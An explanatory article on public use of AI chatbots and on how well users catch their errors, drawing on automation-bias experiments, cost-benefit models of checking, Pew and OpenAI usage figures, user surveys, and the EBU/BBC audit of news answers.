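# Public reliance on AI chatbots and how well users detect their errors

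## What reliance and error detection mean, and how the gap can be measured

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary written language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Hundreds of millions of people now use them to look up facts, draft letters and get advice about their health or money. The answers are often right but sometimes wrong. Psychologists, economists and researchers in human–computer interaction study how often people notice the wrong answers and what makes people believe an answer. A common worry is that the public has taken up chatbots faster than it has learned to catch their errors.

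A chatbot is built around a language model, which Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, define as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Developers train the model to predict the next word in very large collections of text, mostly from the web. To answer a question, the program generates a likely next word, appends it, and repeats until the reply is complete. Many chatbots also search the web first and add the pages they find to the question, so that the reply can draw on them. Nothing in this procedure requires a sentence to be true. The same process produces both correct statements and hallucinations, which are false or invented statements that a model presents as fact. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that hallucinations appear in the same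 fluent and often confident language as correct statements. A chatbot's wrong answer may therefore lack the hesitation that people tend to show when they half-remember a fact. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can mistake fluency and length for accuracy. If the reply cites no sources, the reader has no page or author to judge it by, a problem Sadeddine and colleagues call a "source barrier". If the reply does cite sources, it may still misreport what they contain.

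### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot how heavy her cabin bag may be, and it answers 10 kilograms. Her trust is an attitude, the belief that she can depend on the chatbot's answers. Her reliance is what she does, such as packing 10 kilograms. If the airline's limit is really 8, she has over-relied by accepting a wrong answer. If the limit is 10 but she packs only 8 because she doubts the chatbot, she has under-relied, which means rejecting or ignoring a right answer. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. One answer isn't enough to show it, because someone who accepts everything will look sensible whenever the chatbot is correct. Testing for it requires a series of answers, some of them wrong, to see whether she accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones.

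Verification is checking an answer against another source, in this case the airline's baggage page. Error detection is noticing that a particular answer is wrong, with or without looking anything up. The traveller might detect the error without verifying the answer because she remembers a sign showing an 8-kilogram limit from her last trip. She might also check the page for the wrong class of ticket and miss the error.

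Much of the older research measured trust with questionnaires and treated it as an indicator of how much people use AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone may give a system a high trust rating merely because it agrees with her, or rely on one she distrusts because she has no alternative. A fall in survey ratings of trust in chatbots is therefore poor evidence that people accept fewer wrong answers.

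Researchers define over-reliance in two ways, which give different counts. Suppose the traveller already believed, wrongly, that the limit was 10 kilograms, and the chatbot agreed with her. In 10 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the researchers would have counted this as over-reliance because she ended up with the chatbot's wrong answer. In another 10, they would not have, because they counted only people who switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the stricter definition because nobody can infer reliance from the outcome when a person's first answer matches the AI's advice.

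The strict count covers only the errors the AI caused. The wide count includes every AI error that participants accepted, even if they had already made the same error themselves, so it is the relevant measure of whether people catch a chatbot's mistakes. The strict count also requires participants to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. People at home usually ask a chatbot because they don't have an answer yet, so it is hard to know how far the laboratory figures apply to them.

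Chatbots complicate the measurement further. Older experiments mostly used systems that gave one label, such as "approve" or "reject". Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a chatbot's reply may be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, that a user may accept the recommendation but reject the argument for it, and that influence can build up over many turns. One workaround is to plant known errors. Liu and colleagues inserted plausible false statements into a chatbot's replies to 77 people, then looked for the statements' influence in the finished work. This method gives a clean count of accepted errors, but only of errors that the researchers chose.

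### Automation bias

By the 1990s, before AI chatbots, psychologists had begun to study what pilots did when the cockpit computers that calculated routes and diagnosed faults were wrong. In a 1998 study of pilots flying simulated scenarios, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term automation bias for the errors people make when they treat an automated cue as a substitute for looking and thinking for themselves. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error is following a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

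*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that separates automation bias from ordinary inattention. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights. They kept a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever one of 100 events occurred. Half had a monitoring aid that announced the events, but it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right.

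Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the screen in front of them. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. Reporting only total accuracy would therefore have shown that the aid helped and hidden the harm it did when it failed.

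The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when it was 94%. They would have seemed sceptical on a questionnaire, but they still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions.

Skitka then tested 144 students, alone or in pairs. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside each instruction made a difference to either kind of error. Students taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

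A chatbot user mostly risks errors of commission, though she can also make an error of omission if the chatbot gives her the weight limit but leaves out the size limit. She usually has more time than a student operating a joystick, but her screen has no gauge that is always right, so she has to find a reliable source herself. Shaw and Nave's recent term "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning, is closely related to automation bias. Alberdi et al. (2009), writing about computer aids in health care and elsewhere, warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead about causes, because it suggests a lapse that training would fix, when several different mechanisms produce the same missed error. It is safest to use the word for the outcome, an accepted wrong answer, without assuming a cause.

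### Counting accepted errors

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a theoretical paper on people who label data with an AI assistant, starts from the observation that the final output is wrong only if the AI errs and the person fails to detect the error. Multiplying the probability that both happen by the number of answers gives the expected number of undetected errors.

*Accepted errors = answers used × error rate × share of errors not detected*

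Suppose people use 1,000 chatbot answers, 20% of the answers are wrong, and users catch 40% of the errors. They catch 80 of the 200 wrong answers and accept the other 120. Now suppose the model improves so that only 5% of answers are wrong, but users grow less watchful and catch only 20% of the errors. Out of 1,000 answers, they catch 10 of the 50 wrong ones and accept 40. If use then triples to 3,000 answers, they again accept 120 wrong answers.

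Whether the situation has got worse depends on the measure. An individual user is much better off, because her chance of accepting a wrong answer has fallen from 12% to 4% per question. For a health service or a court that has to deal with the consequences, nothing has changed, because the total number of wrong answers accepted is the same. The detection rate has halved, which on its own would suggest that things had got worse.

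When detection halves from 40% to 20%, the share of errors that get through rises from 60% to 80%, an increase of only a third. Even if users stopped catching errors entirely, accepted errors would rise by only two-thirds, whereas growth in use has no such limit. The effect is larger when users start out catching nearly everything. A fall in detection from 95% to 80% raises the share that gets through from 5% to 20%, which quadruples accepted errors. A decline in detection therefore matters most among careful checkers, which is one reason to look at professionals separately from the general public.

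The formula understates the number of accepted errors when it uses average rates and people are worst at catching errors in the subjects where errors are most common. The mistake is easy to make because error rates usually come from audits and detection rates from experiments, and the two rarely use the same questions. In another invented case, a chatbot gives 500 answers about cooking and 500 about medicine. 10% of the cooking answers are wrong, and users catch 80% of those errors. 30% of the medical answers are wrong, and users catch 20% of those. Users therefore accept 10 errors about cooking and 120 about medicine, or 130 in total. Using the average error rate of 20% and the average detection rate of 50% would give only 100.

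### When a check pays

Users who check less are not necessarily careless. Checking costs time, and it pays only when

*chance of an error × loss from the error × chance the check finds it > cost of checking*

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the traveller would pay $60 at the gate for an overweight bag, that checking the airline's page takes a dollar's worth of her time, and that the page would reveal an error nine times in ten. If one answer in five is wrong, the check is worth 0.20 × $60 × 0.9, or $10.80, and she should make it. At a 5% error rate it is worth $2.70. At 1% it is worth 54 cents, less than the value of her time, so she does better to skip it. At that same 1%, the check would still be worthwhile for anyone with more than about $111 at stake, so a question about drug doses warrants a check even when the error rate is low.

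Several recent models refine the rule. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), which concerns chains of AI programs that pass work to one another, applies it step by step, so a more thorough level of checking is worthwhile only if its extra cost is no more than the loss it prevents by catching more errors. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, subtract the cost of redoing the work after someone finds the error.

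*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how long to check a draft. With steady checking, the worker takes κ minutes on average to find an error in the draft. A found error takes R minutes to repair, and a missed error leads to c minutes of lost time later. Checking saves time only when the error rate q is above a threshold, q† = κ/(c − R). Above that threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†) minutes. With Lijo's example values of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. The formulas then give the following results for a worker who knows the true error rate.

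| Drafts that contain an error | Best checking time | Share of errors the worker catches | Drafts that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

The detection rate falls from 96% to zero, even though the worker never acts foolishly or sends out more bad work than before. As the model improves, the worker first saves time, and quality starts to rise only once checking has stopped. The exact figures depend on the assumption of steady, memoryless search. Lijo finds that the last column is no longer constant under other assumptions, but the general direction stays the same. A fall in the share of errors that people catch is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they have become complacent. To show complacency, a study has to show that they check less than the stakes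 and the error rate warrant.

People may well do that, because they act on the error rate they believe in. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A worker who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses about 7 minutes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) derives a similar asymmetry from a different model. Better AI improves the joint result when people judge its ability accurately, but when they overrate it, they can reduce their effort so fast that, over some range, a better AI makes the joint result worse. Both findings come from mathematical models. Lijo also tested the idea, but on AI reviewers rather than people. When 30% of drafts contained a wrong figure and the reviewer had the true rate,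 no errors remained in the finished briefs. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, errors remained in 22.5% of them. Finding out whether people overrate chatbots requires experiments on their confidence.

Huang and colleagues show that a worker with no bias and a correct view of the AI can still check too little from the employer's point of view, because the employer bears more of the loss from a missed error. The same can happen when a student gives their group a made-up reference, or when a relative passes on advice to a patient.

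People's accounts of their own behavior partly fit the rule. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described adjusting their scrutiny to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI, and some deliberately accepted low-priority work without careful checking. Others had not noticed their attention slipping. One recalled that the AI had cited a nonexistent article, which "snapped me out of it". Self-reports can't establish how common such lapses are, because people can only report the ones they eventually discovered.

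### Why the remaining errors may be harder to catch

People may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, although the discussion so far has assumed that this share stays fixed. One reason to expect a decline is the prevalence effect, in which people searching for something miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this pattern among people labelling data, whose miss rates fell as targets became more common. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of AI output in fields where mistakes are expensive, concludes that, as a result, verifying a highly accurate system can cost more than verifying a mediocre one. The evidence comes from inspection and labelling, where people look for targets all day. The effect may be weaker for someone who asks a chatbot a few questions.

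Another reason, Ibrahim and colleagues argue, is that as AI becomes more capable, its output becomes more convincing, including its mistakes. This is plausible, because once a model stops making obvious mistakes, the ones that remain are subtle, but Ibrahim and colleagues don't measure the effect.

If either is true, it also affects whether users should check. At a 2% error rate, the traveller's look at the airline's page is worth $1.08, which makes it barely worth making. If the page would reveal the error only half the time, because the mistake concerns a footnote about connecting flights, the check is worth 60 cents and she sensibly skips it. According to *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, if employers pay only for the accuracy they observe, the pay needed to keep people checking at all grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) suggests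 that occasional checks are still useful even then, more because they keep the user's trust in line with the system's actual performance than because they catch errors.

### Two trends

The claim that adoption is outpacing error detection compares two trends, so evidence for it must cover both. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a related claim about costs, that unverified use accumulates as the cost of producing work with AI falls exponentially while slow feedback and scarce expertise push up the cost of having a person verify it. This conclusion follows if both costs change as the paper describes. The paper also treats chatbots as a case where checking is intuitive and inexpensive, which is reasonable for a draft email but much less so for a claim about tax law.

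Adoption is easier to track over time than error detection, because companies and pollsters count users repeatedly. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, notes that every pilot project reports accuracy and almost none reports how detectable the errors are. To establish a trend in detection, researchers would have to measure it repeatedly, among comparable people and on the kinds of error that current models make. A single experiment in which users miss most of the errors doesn't show whether detection is getting better or worse.

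Whether more wrong answers are getting through depends on the chatbots' error rate as much as on trends in use and detection. In the invented example above, use tripled while detection halved, a clear case of adoption outpacing detection. Yet the number of accepted errors stayed the same, because the error rate had fallen to a quarter of its earlier level.

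## Usage records and surveys: how many people use chatbots, and what they say about trusting them

Evidence on how many people use chatbots comes from surveys and from company records of accounts and messages. Surveys can include people who have never used a chatbot and can cover opinions as well as use, but they depend on respondents' memory and candour. Company records give exact message counts but don't show what users did with the answers.

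### How many people use chatbots

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults whether they ever use an AI chatbot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% said yes, up from 33% in August 2024. That 49% includes the roughly 24% of adults who use a chatbot at least once a day and the 15% who use one less often than several times a week (Pew Research Center, 2026).

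In 2024, Pew instead asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and it asked only those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would have answered yes in 2024 but should answer no in 2026. The new wording therefore tends to lower the count, and the true rise may be more than 16 points. Pew may also have missed a few users in 2024 by skipping the 28% who had heard nothing about chatbots, which would exaggerate the rise, but few of them can have been knowingly using one.

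Pew Research Center has asked about ChatGPT for longer, and its *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) gives these shares of US adults. The wording changed in the same way before the survey in the last column.

| Age | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |
| 18–29 | 33% | 43% | 58% | 61% |
| 30–49 | 21% | 27% | 41% | 55% |
| 50–64 | 13% | 17% | 25% | 37% |
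| 65 and over | 4% | 6% | 10% | 19% |

Growth in use among people under 30 seems to have nearly stopped. Their use rose by three percentage points in the last year, while use among people aged 30 to 49 rose by 14 points and use among the over-65s almost doubled. The new wording may explain part of the slowdown, because it no longer counts former users. Young adults took up ChatGPT first, so they have had the most time to try it and stop.

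The newer users are probably less sure of themselves. Among chatbot users of all ages, 37% told Pew that they were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, 46% were somewhat confident, and 16% were not too confident or not confident at all. Gottfried and colleagues report high confidence among about three in ten adults under 30 and only 6% of those aged 65 and over. Those figures exaggerate the age gap because they include people who don't use chatbots. Only 66% of the younger group and 23% of the older group use them, so the share of users with high confidence is roughly 45% among the young and 26% among the old, which is still a large difference.

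None of this shows that people are confident they can catch errors. A person who says she is good at using chatbots may mean that she knows how to phrase a request, or just that she can open the app.

### What the companies count

Roughly nine in ten American chatbot users use ChatGPT, so the records of its maker, OpenAI, cover much of chatbot use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analysed those records from the launch in November 2022 to the summer of 2025. Six of its seven authors worked at OpenAI, and the seventh, David Deming, is an economist at Harvard. The paper reports that in July 2025 some 700 million people, equal to about 10% of the world's adults, were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each.

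The count has since risen, although OpenAI has not always defined it the same way. CTV News reported at the end of July 2026 that the company had passed one billion "active users", after reaching 900 million weekly users in late February. The July figure had no stated period, and a monthly count would be larger than a weekly one. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from 29 September, gives the most recent official number, a "collective" 1.2 billion weekly users, which may include people who use OpenAI's other products but not ChatGPT. If the figures are comparable, the number of weekly users grew by about 70% in 14 months.

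The number of messages has grown much faster than that. Chatterji and colleagues count 451 million a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many. New people account for some of the increase, but individuals also use ChatGPT more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who had joined six months earlier were sending 50% more messages a day than when they signed up, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The sample excludes anyone who sent no messages in their first 28 days, so these figures don't cover everyone who opened an account.

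The number of errors people accept depends more on the growth in messages than on the growth in users. If chatbots had given wrong answers at the same rate in June 2025 as a year earlier, and people had noticed the same small share of them, nearly six times as many wrong answers would have gone unnoticed each day. This is only a rough guide, because many messages don't ask for facts and users may ignore the replies.

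The records have gaps too. Chatterji and colleagues counted all messages on personal accounts, but when they classified messages by topic, they excluded users under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. Neither the counts nor the classification covers company or university accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a regularly updated set of statistics that now runs to September 2026, doesn't cover them either. OpenAI's totals include messages from under-18s, but neither the classified sample nor Pew's survey, which covers only adults, shows what they use chatbots for.

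Usage records and surveys agree fairly well on age. Chatterji and colleagues found that users under 26 sent nearly half of all adults' messages. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 have since increased their share in almost every country, by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. Pew's survey table also shows young people well ahead and middle-aged people catching up. Both kinds of evidence are unlikely to have the direction wrong, because surveys rely on what people tell a pollster, while the usage records come from logged messages by people who stated their age.

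An American survey covers only a small share of the people who use chatbots, and that share is probably shrinking. OpenAI reports that weekly use has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia, and that over half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English.

### What people ask for

Pew asked chatbot users about nine purposes. The work figures cover only people with a paid job.

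| Purpose | Share of chatbot users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 86% | 42% |
| Tasks at work | 63% | 38% |
| Fun or entertainment | 51% | 25% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 48% | 24% |
| Medical advice | 42% | 20% |
| Diet and fitness information | 40% | 20% |
| News | 27% | 13% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 10% |
| Companionship | 8% | 4% |

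These figures are the shares of people who have *ever* used a chatbot for each purpose. Someone who once asked about a rash counts the same as someone who asks about her medication every morning. Measuring how often chatbots are used for each purpose requires counting messages. Chatterji and colleagues randomly selected about 1.1 million conversations, took one message from each, and had a language model sort the messages into categories so that no researcher read them.

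Surveys and usage records can give very different impressions. One in five chatbot users in Pew's survey has turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, yet only 1.9% of the messages in OpenAI's sample concerned relationships and personal reflection. These findings can both be true if many people seek such support occasionally. Similarly, Pew's 42% figure for medical advice is good evidence that the practice is widespread, but it doesn't show how many medical answers people receive.

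Nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations fell into three categories: seeking information, practical guidance and writing. Seeking information covers facts that would be the same for anybody, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. Practical guidance is advice tailored to the user, such as a training plan for her fitness level, and includes tutoring, which made up about 10% of all messages. About two-thirds of writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, criticise or translate text that the user had supplied. A user who asks for a shorter version of her own letter can spot a distortion because she knows what the letter should say, but someone who asks for a qualifying time usually has nothing to compare the answer with.

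The researchers also sorted messages by what the user wanted. They classed 49% as "asking" (seeking information or clarification), 40% as "doing" (requesting a piece of text or some other product), and 11% as expressing a view or feeling. Asking was growing faster than doing. In OpenAI's 2026 data, asking is still the largest category outside work, while people are more than twice as likely to want something done at work as elsewhere.

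Asking messages also got better ratings than doing messages, both from users and from a program that estimated user satisfaction. This is weak evidence that the answers were right, because people can be satisfied with a wrong answer if they believe it.

Chatterji and colleagues also estimate that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, mostly because existing users changed their habits. At work, a colleague or editor may read a document before it goes out, but a person planning her own diet usually has no one to check the plan, so any error she misses will probably go uncorrected.

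### Do people use what they distrust?

Americans' opinions of AI are more negative than their use of it would suggest. In Pew's survey, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. Adults under 30 were the heaviest users and also the most pessimistic. Two-thirds of them used chatbots, but 48% expected AI to be bad for society and only 14% expected it to be good.

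Chatbot users and people who are pessimistic about AI may be different people, so these figures can't establish that people rely on answers they don't believe. Among all adults, 49% use chatbots and 40% are pessimistic, so the two groups need not overlap. Among under-30s, 66% use chatbots and 48% expect AI to harm society. Those shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of the age group must be in both groups, and the true overlap is probably much larger.

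Young people also seem to be an exception, because in two other comparisons heavier use goes with a better opinion of AI. Adults with high incomes use chatbots more than those with low incomes (66% against 41%) and are less pessimistic about AI (33% against 40%). Asian Americans have the highest use of any ethnic group in the survey, at 70%, and the lowest pessimism, at 24%.

Much of the distrust in opinion polls is about AI's effects on society or about other kinds of AI, rather than the accuracy of chatbots' answers. This is the best-supported explanation for the apparent contradiction between people's distrust of AI and their trust in its answers. When Pew asked people what kind of AI came to mind first, only 29% named chatbots. Others thought of robots and science fiction, generated images, or search engines. In addition, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure,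 and 63% thought the technology was advancing too quickly. A user may hold both opinions and still believe what ChatGPT tells her about the Boston Marathon. Asked about themselves, 58% of chatbot users said that chatbots help how informed they are, and 10% said that chatbots hurt it.

Among the 51% of adults who do not use chatbots, 45% said distrust of the information was a major reason and another 30% said it was a minor one. This means about 23% of all adults gave distrust as a major reason for not using chatbots. Lack of interest and privacy were more common major reasons, given by 60% and 54% of non-users. People could give more than one reason, so some who cited distrust might not start using a chatbot even if it never made a mistake. Only about a fifth of non-users thought they were at least somewhat likely to use one in the next 12 months.

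Pew published no matching question for users, so we cannot tell from its survey whether they trust the answers more than non-users do. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) reports a much smaller survey of users, in which 153 people, nine in ten of whom used a chatbot at least weekly, rated the statement "I generally trust the chatbot's answers". About 37% agreed, 16% disagreed, and 47% chose the middle of the scale. Pyae recruited through online technology communities, and 70% of the participants were students, so the percentages may not hold for the general public.

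Low stakes partly explain why people use chatbots even when they doubt the answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) collected written answers from 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Several said that they left simple facts, general knowledge and matters of no personal importance unchecked. But 42% of Pew's chatbot users have asked for medical advice and 63% of those with jobs have used a chatbot at work, so low stakes cannot be the whole explanation. Neither Pew nor OpenAI measures what users stood to lose, so the share of use that is low-stakes is unknown.

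The evidence fits better with selective trust, in which people raise or lower their trust in a chatbot for each question. One of Ryser's participants trusted the information completely where it was "ok to be wrong", and 70 to 80% where it had to be correct. Another relied on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on important and complex ones, especially in subjects she did not know. About 11% of participants described adjusting their trust in this way, and only six people expressed unrestricted trust. The 11% is probably too low, because it counts people who brought it up in their own words. If trust does vary like this, people who give one general rating in a survey have to average over very different cases, which may be why nearly half of Pyae's participants chose the middle of the scale.

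Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results, so people can come across AI answers without looking for them and have to scroll past them each time to avoid them. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read these summaries, and another 10% were not sure whether they did. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot, which is more than a fifth of all non-users. It is not clear how many of these readers avoid chatbots because of concerns about accuracy, and people may read a summary without believing it.

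### What users say about checking

The share of users who say they check a chatbot's answers depends heavily on who asks and how. In Ryser's study, 38% said they always verify the answers, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. In Pyae's study, 67% of participants agreed with the statement "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it".

Results from larger commercial surveys are less flattering. Ryser and colleagues cite the EY AI Sentiment Index of 2025, in which fewer than one in three users regularly verified AI-generated content (27% in Germany). They also cite a 2025 study of many countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy and over half reported mistakes at work that came from relying on it too much. The 66% figure, as quoted, doesn't show how often employees skipped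 the check, so it could include both people who skipped it once and people who have never checked.

These surveys don't necessarily contradict one another. A person who checks facts for a university essay but not recipes could truthfully say that she checks selectively, that she double-checks before acting, and that she has relied on an answer without verifying it. The samples also differ. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and 82% of their participants already knew what a hallucination was. They suggest that their results represent people of similar cultural background, but people this well informed probably check answers more than most. The percentages don't form a trend, because each survey asked different people a different question.

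Accounts of when people check are more consistent. Ryser's participants verified answers for university work and for their jobs, where a mistake would have consequences. One decided whether to check by considering how much damage a wrong answer could do, how well her own knowledge would let her judge it, and how illogical it seemed. Her first consideration is close to the cost-benefit rule for checking, and the workers in *Looks Fine to Me* gave similar accounts. In Pyae's survey of frequent and mostly technical users, 68% said they always verify factual content, 52% numbers and 48% output for work, while 8.5% said they rarely verify anything.

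Checking answers because they seem illogical works less well, since plausible errors get through. Several of Ryser's participants went by instinct, and one verified answers only if they seemed "wrong or unclear". Suppose, to invent some figures, that a chatbot gives such a user 20 wrong answers and only five look odd. If she checks those five and finds every error, she still accepts the other 15, yet she can truthfully say that she checks whenever something seems off. This is a serious weakness because hallucinations are often fluent and plausible. Ryser and colleagues nevertheless recommend intuition as a quick filter when checking isn't feasible, while warning that it can inspire unwarranted confidence. Their advice is reasonable only if the user remembers that an answer that passes the filter has not been verified.

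Only 3% of Ryser's participants gave a reason for skipping checks. One had thought that ChatGPT was "reputable", and another trusted that the information came from valid Google sources. Both had a mistaken idea of where the answers come from, so they may have underestimated the chance of an error. Neither seems to have weighed the effort of checking against the benefit.

Pyae found almost no sign that people who trust a chatbot more check it less. The correlation between trust and double-checking was 0.01, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means that checking falls steadily as trust rises. Pyae concludes that checking has become a routine, like proofreading, that people keep up whether or not they trust the text. One participant said "I usually trust" but "i always check the response".

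The near-zero correlation between trust and checking is uncertain. When Pyae removed five participants who had given every statement the same rating, it moved from 0.01 to −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.04. Pyae treats this as the same result because the interval still includes zero. But the interval also includes a modest tendency for more trusting people to check less, and an estimate that changes this much when five people are removed is weak evidence. The survey also measured each attitude with a single statement, and the noise in such measurements tends to pull a correlation towards zero. The results make a strong link between trust and checking unlikely among people like these, but they don't show that the two are independent.

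Experience of errors seems to have a limited effect on trust. Of Ryser's participants, 68% said they had encountered a hallucination. Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a significant one. Some of that last group lost trust because of an example of a hallucination in the questionnaire itself. "Damn, now I have even less trust", wrote one, who had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts. Their answers are partly a reaction to the study, so they are a poor guide to how much ordinary experience with chatbots has affected the public's trust.

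The main limit of self-reports is that they cannot show what share of errors users detect. A user who has received no false answers and a user who has believed every one of them will both say that they have noticed none. Of Ryser's participants, 18% said that they had never encountered a hallucination and 14% were unsure. One participant recognized that they might have missed some: "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

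Self-reports about checking are also unreliable because most people know they ought to check, and some will claim to do it more than they do. Several of Ryser's participants said they always verify a chatbot's output but, elsewhere in the same questionnaire, described relying on its summaries without question. They weren't necessarily lying, since they may not have thought of a summary as something to verify, though summaries can be wrong as easily as other answers. Even a truthful report of checking doesn't show whether the check would have found the error.

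The word "double-check" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify what the user checks the answer against. Pyae notes that users can look at outside sources, but can also ask the chatbot for a new response or an explanation of its reasoning. Someone who types "are you sure?" and gets a yes could therefore agree that she double-checks. Three-quarters of Pyae's participants often asked the chatbot to rephrase, shorten or improve an answer, and those who did so were more satisfied with chatbots. Double-checking had a much weaker link with satisfaction, perhaps because asking for a better answer gives the user something new to use, while a successful check often leaves her with the same answer.

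Asking the same chatbot again does not check the answer against another source. The second reply comes from the same model, so it is likely to repeat any falsehood the model learned in training. Two matching replies are therefore weaker evidence than two matching sources. If the replies conflict, the user learns that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Challenging the chatbot can make matters worse if it simply agrees. One of Pyae's participants found it "a bit suspicious" when the chatbot apologised and accepted a complaint without proper reasoning.

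Asking a chatbot a follow-up question helps when it gives the user something to check the answer against, such as a linked web page that the user then reads or a calculation the user can follow. Surveys rarely distinguish such questions from simply asking the chatbot whether it is sure. Conversation logs can partly distinguish them because they record the follow-up question, but they don't record the user's visits to other websites.

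## Audits of answers: how often chatbots are wrong

An audit measures a chatbot's error rate directly by asking it a set of questions and comparing each reply with a standard for a right answer. The grader may be a person or another program. The choice of questions, standard and grader can all change the result. Suppose a chatbot gives a traveller the right weight limit for her bag but links to another airline's page. A grader who checks only the weight will pass the reply, while one who also opens the link may fail it. The chatbot may also get the weight wrong if the auditor asks about a small airline that changed its rules last week.

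### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the BBC led with the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not pick them to be difficult. Then 271 journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 replies without knowing which assistant had written each one.

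They rated each reply on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a slant that the source doesn't have). On each point a reply could have no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of replies. Significant issues were most common in sourcing, at 31% of replies, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Counting minor issues too, 81% of replies had at least one issue.

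A reply with every fact right counts towards the 45% if it has no link to a source or links to an irrelevant page. Some outlets nonetheless reported the figure as a share of wrong answers, including MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, whose headline was *AI Chatbots Get Nearly Half of News Content Wrong, Study Finds*. The 20% is much closer to an error rate, but it isn't quite the share of questions that the assistants got wrong, because one misleading detail is enough for a reply to count. ChatGPT, for example, wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, when they had begun while his appeal was under way. The BBC's reviewer called this "materially inaccurate", although a reader might still have learned correctly what had happened to the man.

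In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope, weeks after Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's reply also gave the date of Francis's death.

The four assistants were about equally inaccurate, with significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their replies. They differed mainly in how they cited sources.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
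|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

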